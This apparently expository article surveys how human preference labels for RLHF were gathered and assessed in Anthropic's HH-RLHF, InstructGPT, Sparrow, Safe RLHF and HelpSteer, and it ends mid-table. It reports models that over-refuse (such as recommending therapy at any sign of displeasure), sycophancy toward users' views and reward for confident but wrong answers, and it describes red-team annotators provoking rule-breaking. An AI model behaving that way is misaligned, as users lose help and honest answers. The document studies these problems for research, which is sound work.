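When Anthropic first reviewed its annotators, roughly 20 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers judged these people mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, because they suspected that good writers would also be good judges of replies, and because writing is easy to spot-check. They didn't filter anyone by agreement, and they report no test of whether the better writers were better judges. Each annotator had separate conversations, so a pair of replies would normally get one vote, and any averaging over annotators had to happen inside the reward model, across different pairs.

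Anthropic gave the annotators some guidance, telling them that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only replies that were both honest and helpful. But it didn't expect them to check many facts, and the annotators often preferred replies with links that didn't work.

### Low agreement and useful models

Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 of the pairs themselves and agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6±1.5% of the time. OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries is a closer comparison because it also measured agreement between annotators and researchers, which was 77%. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.54 for OpenAI's summaries and 0.26 for Anthropic's pairs.

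The figures don't show that the missing definitions caused the whole difference. With 320 pairs, sampling error is about five points in either direction, and Bai and colleagues suspect that their sample was unusually hard, because the reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set. The tasks differ too. Two replies in an open conversation can be good in unrelated ways, and choosing between them gets harder as the models improve. Anthropic's final reward model predicted the annotators' choice 74% of the time for replies from the earliest models and 67% for replies from the latest.

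It is also unclear what OpenAI's screening achieved. Choosing annotators who agreed with the researchers didn't produce a group with unusually high agreement among themselves. The company hired a second group from the same vendors, without screening them, to check whether other people would like the model as much. They did, and they agreed with one another 77.3±1.3% of the time, more than the screened group. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The screened annotators may have noticed more faults and so had more to disagree about, or the two groups may have labelled different material.

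Both datasets produced useful models. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and they also preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. To test how much the result depended on who did the labelling, the researchers split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models were 69.6% accurate on the group left out of training and 72.4% accurate on the groups they were trained on. All the annotators came through the same hiring process, though, so the test gives little evidence of how well the labels represent other people.

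For Anthropic, the best evidence comes from a test its researchers had written earlier, with pairs of answers designed to differ in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. The reward model chose the intended answer 86% of the time, while people had averaged 75% in another company's study. On the 320 pairs, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, which suggests that many of the annotators' errors were random.

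Bai and colleagues also had professional writers compose replies, and annotators preferred the trained model's replies about 57% of the time. This is weaker evidence because the researchers considered many of the writers' prompts easy, and the judges came from the pool of annotators whose preferences had shaped the model. The writers were also not always reliable. One claimed that 16% of fracking sites had led to oil spills and other accidents, which the researchers thought was arguably misleading.

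### "Choose the more harmful reply"

In the red-teaming task, Anthropic's annotators picked the more harmful of the two replies. For any one pair, this gives the same information as picking the less harmful reply, since developers can reverse the label. But the chosen reply stays in the conversation, so the choice changes which pairs come next.

Suppose an annotator asks for help with robbing a bank. One reply declines and asks whether the user is in financial trouble, and the other suggests wearing a mask. The annotator picks the reply that suggests the mask. Training will correctly rank the other reply higher, but the conversation continues from the chosen one, so the dataset has no example of how the model should respond if the user starts talking about their debts. After the first turn, annotators were comparing replies in conversations that had already gone wrong. Bai and colleagues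 wrote that models could learn from this data what not to do, but not what a sophisticated response to a harmful request would look like.

The question also covered only harm. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is about as harmless as a reply can be. A model that explains the problem and tries to change the user's mind does something harder and more useful, but it can't score much higher for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues call such a model a "hostage negotiator" and argue that their data made it very hard to train one.

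They noticed the effect earlier in the project, when many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. The scores fit this account, because the model's replies to red-teaming prompts scored near the top of the range found in the comparison data, where there was little left to learn from, while its replies to helpfulness prompts were still in the ordinary range. The model had therefore learned to refuse long before it learned to be as helpful as the data allowed.

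The researchers chose the wording for two practical reasons. They wanted annotators to be able to trick the model fully, because they were also studying how models fail. In early versions of the experiment, annotators who were trying to provoke harmful replies but had to pick the least harmful one also sometimes got confused and entered the wrong choice.

Asking for the less harmful reply would keep the conversation from getting steadily worse, but it would still fully reward a flat refusal. Bai and colleagues recommend asking for the best possible reply, which deals with both problems. They didn't compare the wordings in an experiment, so their work doesn't show how much the original question contributed. It was clearly not the only cause, because they partly fixed the problem without changing any labels, by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

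Some of the conflict would probably remain under any wording. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on the red-teaming ones, and vice versa. A model that has learned to reward answering will rank a robbery plan above a refusal. Training on both solved most of this, especially for large reward models, which seem better at distinguishing the two kinds of request. When the researchers gave the red-teaming comparisons ten times as much weight, the smallest reward model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness and the largest 1.5%.

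### What the annotators' own criteria turned out to be

Anthropic published its comparisons, now known as HH-RLHF, so other researchers could work out what its annotators had rewarded. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did this without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned the two replies in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network split each difference into a few recurring features, and a language model described each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, with length held constant.

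In HH-RLHF, annotators were 14 percentage points less likely to prefer replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, and 7 points more likely to prefer replies that gave advice directly, without first asking a clarifying question. They were also 14 points less likely to prefer replies that engaged with violent or illegal requests, so on this matter the labels match what Anthropic presumably wanted.

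OpenAI's instructions count asking for clarification as helpful when a request is too confusing. Anthropic's annotators had no such rule, and they generally disliked being asked to clarify. Their dislike may often have been justified, since they had written the requests and presumably thought them clear. But Movva and colleagues warn that a model may learn to avoid any sign of uncertainty, even though the annotators only wanted an answer where one was possible.

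Anthropic had already seen something similar in its own tests. The three pairs of answers on which its reward model was most confidently wrong all involved failures of honesty. In the worst, someone asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the respondent admits to not knowing. The other is a polished explanation that wrongly puts the total number of electors at 270, the number needed to win, instead of 538. The reward model strongly preferred the second. Bai and colleagues point out that people wrote both answers, whereas the reward model had been trained only on text by language models, so the example may exaggerate the problem.

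InstructGPT, by contrast, hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Annotators may then have rewarded hedging in general. Leaving the matter to annotators seems to have produced labels that penalize doubt, whereas the written rule seems to have made InstructGPT express too much of it. The two projects differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but it suggests that a written rule can push a model too far as easily as annotators' own preferences can.

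These audits find correlations, and a feature's description can be misleading. In another of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues examined, replies that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The annotators were mostly in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggested that they objected to irrelevant mentions of sustainability. A reward model trained on such labels could easily learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

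The same feature can also raise a response's chance of winning in one dataset and lower it in another. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusals were 31 points less likely to win, often against replies with unsafe content. LMArena's users and Anthropic's paid annotators both went by their own sense of a good answer, but Anthropic had asked its annotators to look for harm, while LMArena's users had come to try out chatbots.

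*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It analysed Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and found that a reply was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Anthropic's design may have encouraged this, because the annotator choosing between replies was also the user being flattered. An annotator ranking answers to a stranger's prompt has less of a personal stake. This is only a plausible explanation, since the study didn't compare the two arrangements.

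### When the criteria conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, examined cases where principles conflict. In their example, a user asks why they feel tired and have trouble concentrating. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to a doctor and avoid causing alarm. One reply lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possibilities, which may be accurate but is alarming. Another says that the user is surely healthy and needs more sleep. Two annotators who accept all three principles can still choose different replies because they rank the principles differently.

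Buyl and colleagues call this freedom "discretion" and use legal theory to analyse it. Judges also have to weigh conflicting principles, but they give reasons, and other courts can review and correct their decisions. Annotators make many more decisions, each minor, and are not asked to explain them. To measure annotators' discretion, the researchers checked which of two replies each principle favoured on its own. If the principles conflict, or none of them favours either reply, the annotator has to use discretion. If they all favour the same reply and the annotator picks the other, the researchers treat the choice as arbitrary.

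They applied this to HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, and concluded that annotators had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Harvard SEAS's summary, *SEAS researchers expose hidden alignment discretion shaping AI behavior*, says annotators often overrode what the written rules would suggest. That description is unfair for Anthropic's data, because its annotators had hardly any written rules to override. An arbitrary choice in this sense may be careless, or it may reflect something the annotator cared about that wasn't on the researchers' list.

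Whatever the answer to that question, the study found that reward models trained on the human labels closely reproduced the annotators' priorities, but reinforcement learning didn't reliably pass those priorities on to the language model. If this holds more widely, a carefully written rule for conflicts, like OpenAI's, could shape the labels and the reward model without changing how the language model behaves.

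### Whose judgment the labels record

The two schemes look like examples of a distinction that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) drew in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In a prescriptive scheme, designers want annotators to apply one view of the task consistently, so disagreement is a sign of mistakes or unclear guidelines. In a descriptive scheme, designers want to learn what different people think, so disagreement is part of the result. Neither is better in general, but designers should choose one and say which, because people who use the labels need to know what they represent.

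OpenAI's scheme is mostly prescriptive, with definitions, rules and a screening test based on the researchers' own labels. But Ouyang and colleagues say that the average preference may be the wrong target when annotators disagree, and that for text affecting a minority group, that group's members should perhaps count for more. This is a descriptive concern, and they can do little to address it with their data because most comparisons have only one annotator.

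Anthropic's instructions are descriptive, since they ask for each annotator's own view, but the labels were not treated that way afterwards. With one vote on each pair and one reward model for everyone, a difference of opinion between two annotators looks the same as a mistake by one of them. And if the aim was to record what annotators thought, 63% agreement with the researchers isn't "poor", because that judgment takes the researchers' views as the standard.

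Coyne divides the possibilities further, by asking why designers should care what an annotator says. He gives three answers, which lead to different choices about whom to hire and how to check their work:

| Role | Why the annotator's judgment counts | Whom to hire | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | It predicts what the designers would have said | People who judge as the designers do | Against the designers' own labels |
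| Evidence about facts | It helps establish what is true | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement between annotators |
| Evidence about a community's views | It shows what the community thinks | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Without expecting agreement |
| Authority | The annotators have standing to decide | A random, representative group | Without expecting agreement |

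He classes InstructGPT as extension. Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences as researchers. He classes Anthropic's scheme as evidence, because the company looked for people with good judgment and let them use it. Neither company's annotators had authority in his sense, because neither company had drawn them at random from the public or agreed to be bound by their decisions.

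Coyne argues that both schemes give annotators incompatible roles. OpenAI wanted annotators to judge as its researchers would, but it also tested them on sensitive speech and asked which groups they could speak for, as if they knew something the researchers didn't. Anthropic wanted independent judgments, but it kept a Slack channel where, according to Coyne, it discussed hard cases with annotators and so diluted their views with its own. He adds that an instruction to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" doesn't specify whether annotators should apply company policy, public opinion or their own values. Annotators will choose differently, which he thinks may partly explain why agreement is so often low.

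The best reply on OpenAI's behalf comes from Coyne's own paper. He allows that extension and evidence can be mixed coherently in one case, when the designers prefer to follow some standard outside themselves. If OpenAI's researchers wanted the model to avoid what various groups find offensive, hiring people who can recognise it would be one way to carry out the researchers' wishes. Ouyang and colleagues say they wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. Coyne doesn't think the exception covers their case, but it seems to fit at least the question about cultural groups.

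It fits the test on sensitive speech less well, because the researchers compared candidates with their own labels. A candidate who knew better than they did what a particular group finds hurtful could have lost points for it. The test was ordinary extension, with no mixture, if the researchers were the standard, but if the groups were the standard, the researchers compared candidates with the wrong labels. OpenAI could have found out how much this mattered by having members of those groups label some of the same texts.

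The charge against Anthropic is weaker. Bai and colleagues say the Slack channel was meant to ensure fair pay and let annotators report problems, and they don't mention discussing hard cases. They measured annotators' agreement with researchers only afterwards and didn't use it to select annotators. The instruction that lying isn't helpful would be a better example of mixed roles, because the researchers did impose their own judgment there, though even that seems reasonable to settle in advance.

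Coyne's complaint about vague instructions is harder to answer, but it is untested. OpenAI's unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77% of the time, so the instructions can't have been very confusing, although annotators may have shared a reading that OpenAI didn't intend. An experiment could test the complaint by giving the same pairs to three groups, asking one to judge by company policy, another by most people's view and the third by their own, and measuring how often the labels differ.

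Coyne recommends splitting the task by quality rather than looking for a single role for annotators. Designers can reasonably decide an assistant's tone themselves, while questions about the right dose of a medicine need people who know the answer, and a representative group may be best placed to decide whether the assistant should take sides in a political controversy. He admits that somebody must still decide how much each quality counts. Anthropic had partly done this by collecting judgments of helpfulness and harm in separate tasks, but it then trained one reward model on both sets, and no annotator had judged the same pair of replies for both qualities.

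## Safe RLHF, 2023: asking about helpfulness and harm separately

In 2023, researchers at Peking University had annotators rank the same answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and trained a separate model on each ranking. DeepMind had divided the task into more parts in 2022.

### Sparrow: one rule at a time

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers questions and can search the web. The researchers turned "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 short rules, each understandable on its own. One is "Do not make statements which are threatening." Another bars the chatbot from offering financial advice but lets it answer general questions about investment.

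Annotators had two tasks. The first was to pick the best of several replies, as in other RLHF projects. The second was to try to get Sparrow to break a single rule they were shown, then rate whether it had on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers dropped the "unsure" answers and reduced the rest to break or follow. They collected 14,576 of these rule-breaking conversations and used 70% of them to train a rule model. The model takes the text of a rule as input along with the conversation, so it can estimate the probability of a violation for every rule. In reinforcement learning, a reply's reward was its preference score plus the average of its rule scores, minus a small penalty for length.

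When the researchers trained Sparrow only on preference scores, people liked its replies much more, but it also broke more rules. The final version broke a given rule in 8% of the conversations where annotators tried to make it do so. It did not improve on the rules about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, or medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect annotators' well-being. They point out that many of the annotators who chose the best reply had never worked with the rules, and may have unknowingly chosen replies that broke them.

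Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules produce better labels than a general question about harm. Annotators held 1,078 conversations with an earlier model, half aimed at a specific rule and half at the general rule "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". Other annotators then judged the conversations against all the rules, with two people for each rule and at most five rules per person. The researchers merged the answers on the specific harm rules into a single judgment of whether the conversation broke any of them. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.53 for the merged judgment and 0.37 for the general rule. The merged judgment combines more individual judgments than the general one, so the wording of the rules may not explain the whole gain.

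The separate labels also improved the model trained on them. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a classifier trained on the separate labels, with the rules as input, identified the violation 85% of the time. A classifier trained on the same annotations merged into "safe" and "unsafe" did so 77% of the time. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

A list of rules covers only the harms its writers thought of. In at least 19 of the conversations aimed at general harm, annotators got the model to do something harmful that no specific rule covered, so there is a good case for keeping a general question alongside the list.

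### Fourteen harm categories and two rankings

The Peking University team published its method in two papers. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset and the labelling instructions, and *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes how to train on such labels. About 70 annotators labelled the data.

Annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Annotators judged the question and answer together, because a good answer can remove the risk posed by a harmful question. For example, an answer that agrees with a user's prejudiced remark is unsafe, but one that objects to it can be safe.

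Next, annotators saw several answers to the same prompt and ranked them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while answer B is well structured and does what the user asked. B ranks higher for helpfulness, A ranks higher for harmlessness, and only A is labeled safe. A single overall preference wouldn't show that the two rankings conflict.

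Anthropic had run into the problem that a flat refusal was about as harmless as a reply could be. To avoid this, Ji and colleagues told annotators ranking harmlessness that a refusal is safe, but that an answer with advice, facts and moral guidance is safer. This rewards a model for doing more than refusing, but it also means the ranking partly measures helpfulness, which it was supposed to exclude.

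The scheme handled accuracy less well. The instructions say "we do not consider Honesty!" except where a false statement affects safety, law or morality. In one example, annotators are to label a wildly wrong account of what happened on 6 January 2021 as safe because the mistake endangers nobody. The helpfulness ranking doesn't catch such mistakes either, because the instructions tell annotators to ignore correctness, even though the paper itself treats accuracy as part of helpfulness. The answer with the wrong oven temperature would probably be ranked as more helpful and count as safe, so the labels wouldn't record the error.

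### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The helpfulness ranking trains an ordinary reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. The harmlessness ranking and the safe/unsafe labels together train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher numbers. For each pair, its loss is

loss = −log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse · C_worse) − log σ(s_better · C_better)

Here C is the cost, "worse" means the answer ranked as more harmful, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss again. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

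Suppose the model gives the refusal in the serial-killer example a cost of −1 and the other answer a cost of +1. The three terms of the loss are then 0.13, 0.31 and 0.31, for a total of 0.75. Adding 100 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged, but the refusal now has a cost of 99 despite its safe label, and the loss rises to about 99. The cost model's zero point therefore marks the border between safe and unsafe, whereas a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Dai and colleagues explain the last two terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer exactly on that border.

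Developers need this zero point to set a limit on harm. Safe RLHF makes the average reward as high as possible while keeping the average cost at or below a limit:

maximise: average R − λ · (average C − limit)

λ is the weight on harm, and the program adjusts it during training. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and the model learns mainly to be safer. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. With only the ranking, a limit of zero would be meaningless, because nobody could tell which answers had costs below zero.

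Ideally, every answer would have a cost below zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so the method limits the average cost. Answers with costs of −5, −5 and +4 average −2, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the third answer is unsafe. A stricter limit leaves less room for unsafe answers. The researchers used a limit of zero in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, and before each of those two rounds they also added prompts that had tricked the model. After all three rounds, annotators judged 2.45% of the model's answers to the test prompts harmful, down from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B.

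### One label against two

To test the split directly, Dai and colleagues had annotators give one overall preference for each pair of answers from the first round, then trained a model on these labels with ordinary RLHF.

Annotators agreed on 61.65% of the overall preferences, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Assuming no ties, the chance-corrected figures are roughly 0.23, 0.38 and 0.33, respectively. When researchers checked a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall labels. The model trained on overall preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

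Ji and colleagues report a similar experiment with exact figures. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compared each trained model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B:

| Labels used in training | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| One overall preference | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| Helpfulness ranking, plus the average of 14 harm classifiers | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| Helpfulness ranking, plus the highest of 14 harm classifiers | 74.00% | 64.50% |
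| Safe RLHF: both rankings and the safe/unsafe label | 85.57% | 82.57% |

Here the model trained on a single overall preference label does much worse than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harm. But splitting the label does not always help. The models in the middle rows also learned from separate labels for helpfulness and harm, but without the harmlessness ranking they did worse on harm than the single-label model.

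These results don't isolate the effect of asking two questions instead of one, because several other things also changed, most importantly the training method. The model with one label was trained with ordinary RLHF, while Safe RLHF added the self-adjusting weight λ. This weight seems to account for part of the gain, because Dai and colleagues also trained models on the separate labels with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100, and all of them did worse than Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF also had more information about each pair, including the safe/unsafe labels.

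In the BeaverTails scheme, annotators see the safe/unsafe labels before they rank answers for harmlessness, and must rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. This rule can inflate the agreement figure, because two annotators who follow it will always agree on a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer. If a quarter of the pairs were like this, 66.53% agreement on harmlessness overall would mean only about 55% on the rest. The rule can't explain the higher agreement on helpfulness, because it doesn't apply to that ranking.

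The advantage looks less secure in the full BeaverTails dataset. Agreement there was 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, about the same as for the single label in the direct comparison. The two datasets contain different answers, so this doesn't refute the result, but agreement varied about as much between two datasets labelled under the same scheme as it did between the schemes. Agreement on the safe/unsafe label in the full dataset was much higher, at 81.68%, or a kappa of about 0.63. Deciding whether an answer falls into any of 14 described categories seems to be easier than deciding which of two answers is less harmful, especially when both are refusals.

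Instructions and training may also have favoured the separate questions. Annotators at first found the two artificially separated qualities hard to grasp, so the researchers wrote guides with examples. The paper doesn't describe a similar guide for the overall preference. The researchers also accepted a batch of labels only if it reached 90% approval, so a figure of "at least 90%" partly results from sending bad batches back.

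Better instructions can raise agreement this much without splitting the question. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that judge answers about images, describes several rounds of pilot labelling. The researchers told annotators to look for omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major ones. Unanimous agreement on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

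GPT-4's verdicts on harmlessness are not a clean measure either, because a safe model could win by being more helpful. In Dai and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-4's instructions list the same 14 categories that the annotators used, and add that once an answer is safe it "has to try to bring more helpful information". Human evaluators also compared the successive versions of Safe RLHF, and their verdicts mostly matched GPT-4's, but the win rates for the model trained on one label come from GPT-4.

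### What one overall score hides

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) provide better evidence on overall judgments in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, a study that trained no models. They had one group of crowdworkers rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria the workers thought important. A different group checked the same answers for ten types of error, marking each present or absent. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating.

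Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall rating the most. Factual errors, and statements that misrepresented material in the user's request, lowered it much less. Annotators can spot a refusal at a glance but have to work to check a fact, so an overall rating may reflect what is easy to see more than what users need. Harmful content had no measurable effect on the rating, but less than 1% of the sampled answers contained any, so the study can't show whether annotators would have penalised it.

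In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to write either confidently or cautiously. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors without seeing these instructions, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. They set aside refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
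| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what they were testing and their labels aren't perfect, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. Confident answers also got higher overall ratings (the correlation between confidence and rating was 0.68), so a reward model trained on such ratings could easily learn to reward confidence.

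These crowdworkers had been asked specifically about factual accuracy and told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so separating accuracy from the overall rating didn't solve the problem. A separate question lets annotators record an error, but they still have to find it. For Sparrow, DeepMind made this easier by showing annotators the web passage behind an answer and asking whether it supported the answer. The passage may be wrong, so this doesn't establish whether the answer is true, but annotators can judge whether the passage supports it without doing any research.

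### Criteria that run together

Asking separate questions is only useful if annotators can judge each criterion separately. Hosking and colleagues tested this by pairing some answers with the wrong prompts. An answer about making gin, shown with a question about bicycles, should lose marks for relevance but not for factual accuracy, because annotators were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators correctly marked these answers as less relevant, but they also found more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. This is a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of separate qualities. The researchers suspect that annotators decide early that an answer is bad and then expect to find errors in it.

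Rating specific criteria can also influence the overall judgment. When annotators checked a list of errors before giving an overall rating, their ratings followed those errors more closely than the ratings of people who had never seen the list. If the same person rates both the criteria and the overall response, the criteria will explain the overall judgment well, partly because the annotator was prompted to think about them. Asking for the overall preference first, or asking different people, would limit this effect. MultiPref, a dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), records preferences on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness alongside other details of each comparison.

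Some criteria overlap by definition. In BeaverTails, hate speech and discrimination often occur together, with a correlation of 0.41, and "violence" overlaps with "non-violent unethical behaviour" because the violence category includes inciting or assisting crimes. An answer that falls into three categories isn't necessarily worse than one that falls into one. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is why averaging the scores of the 14 harm classifiers worked worse than taking the highest score.

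Helpfulness and harmlessness are easier to tell apart. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) ran a classifier over the BeaverTails answers labelled harmless and found that 19% were unhelpful. A classifier's judgment is weaker evidence than a person's, but the result is consistent with these being two qualities that a single label would confuse.

Every extra question also costs money and takes up annotators' attention. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of answers checked for errors, and £0.30 for each pair given overall ratings. DeepMind limited each person to five rules, so judging one conversation against all 23 would take at least five people, or ten with two opinions on each rule. In its normal labelling, DeepMind avoided this by having annotators judge each conversation against only one or a few rules.

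### Someone still has to set the trade-off

With separate labels, developers rather than annotators decide how much harm a helpful answer may do. In Safe RLHF, the researchers made this decision when they set the cost limit, first at zero and later at −3. For Sparrow, DeepMind averaged the rule scores, so a rule against needless repetition had the same weight as a rule against threats. Developers can at least change these weights after collecting the data, as Glaese and colleagues note, whereas with overall preference labels they would have to pay for new ones.

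Two papers from 2026 give some idea of how much the weights matter. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which trains a model to judge speech, had people compare recordings on five criteria and overall. Adding up the five results predicted the overall preference at least as well as a more flexible model with separate weights, which was right 92.1% of the time. On a set of English–Spanish comparisons, where annotators agreed less, the simple sum was right 82.6% of the time. If this held for chatbots, separate criteria would help developers understand a preference but would seldom change the winner. But the researchers had dropped comparisons where neither recording won an overall majority, and the weights probably matter most in those. Halo effects could also make the five criteria look more alike than they are. And the criteria conflict much less in most speech recordings than helpfulness and harmlessness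 do when a serial killer asks for advice.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) combines separate labels by a fixed order of priority instead of adding them up. Language models, not people, judged legal answers on criteria such as correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the sources. When the researchers rebuilt the preferences from other models' labels, 91.7% of the 1,220 pairs kept the same winner and only 1.2% reversed, so most disagreements about a criterion didn't change which answer won. The order of priority stayed the same throughout, so this test can't show whether that order was right.

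*Beyond Binary Preference* (2026), on image generation, argues against combining the criteria into one verdict. Its researchers worked with experts and found that one painting may have good composition but blurred edges, while another has clear edges but poor lighting. They conclude that neither is simply better and that training should use the separate judgments directly. Chatbot developers can do this too, but the model still has to give one answer when a user asks for something dangerous.

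Coyne suggests that developers also ask annotators, as representatives of their community, how much weight to give helpfulness and harmlessness. The Peking University annotators would have been a poor choice for this because they weren't a representative group. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data.

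## NVIDIA's HelpSteer data: scores, comparisons and strength of preference

Between 2023 and 2025, NVIDIA released a series of human feedback datasets called HelpSteer. For the first, annotators scored each answer on its own. NVIDIA later had annotators compare answers they had already scored, so researchers could test both scores and comparisons on the same answers. Annotators also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, a detail developers usually discard before training.

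| Dataset | What annotators recorded | Annotators per item | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, 2023 | Five ratings, 0 to 4 | 1 | 37,120 answers |
| HelpSteer2, June 2024 | Five ratings, 0 to 4 | 3 to 5 | 21,362 answers |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, October 2024 | Better answer, strength, written reason | 3 to 5 | 7,118 pairs |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Better answer, strength, short reason | 3 to 5 | 40,476 pairs |

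### Five ratings for every answer

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators rate answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, to keep models from learning length as a proxy for quality. The complexity and verbosity ratings describe an answer more than they grade it. A 4 for verbosity means a lot of detail, which the user may or may not have wanted. Annotators took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers.

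Ratings also need fewer judgments when a prompt has many answers: ten answers need ten ratings but 45 comparisons.

For the second dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used at least three annotators per sample instead of one, because early tests suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated the sample. Each annotator rated both answers to a prompt, one after the other, so the ratings relied partly on comparison. The paper reports that this gave better calibrated scores.

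The researchers trained the same base model on each dataset, and it scored 66.1% on RewardBench with HelpSteer and 88.8% with HelpSteer2. The extra annotators can't account for the whole improvement, because HelpSteer2 also had prompts from real users and answers from stronger, more varied models.

Annotators may not have been making five separate judgments. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so a reward model could learn little from one that it couldn't learn from the other. By contrast, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2, which is useful if the aim is to stop models from confusing the two.

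### Rules for "slightly", "better" and "much better"

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons. After rating both answers, annotators chose the better one, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and then wrote a reason. This scale records the size of the difference, whereas OpenAI's 9-point scale of 2020 recorded how sure the annotator was. Annotators could say that neither answer was valid, but they couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences.

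The guidelines rank following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of taste, and annotators shouldn't use it if the answers differ in correctness. If two answers tie on everything else, annotators should prefer the shorter one. "Much better" applies when one answer is correct and the other isn't. An annotator following these rules would have to call the short answer with the right oven temperature much better than the friendly one with the wrong temperature, even if they felt the two were close.

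The rules help less when both answers are correct. A minor difference in clarity or formatting makes an answer slightly better, and a major one makes it much better, but annotators must decide for themselves what counts as major.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale with more than 6,400 annotators, including people with science degrees, software engineers and speakers of 13 languages besides English. The researchers told the software engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons picked the right program just 54.8% of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, a test where only correctness matters. The researchers suspect that their instructions were the reason. If so, the low score reflects a difference between what the annotators were told to judge and what JudgeBench measures.

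### Agreement before and after filtering

NVIDIA reports agreement as a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D is the average squared difference between two annotators' scores, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1. On the preference scale, a split between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" counts as a small disagreement, even though the annotators preferred different responses. These figures aren't comparable with the ordinary kappas for OpenAI's and Anthropic's labels.

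| Labels | First labels | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
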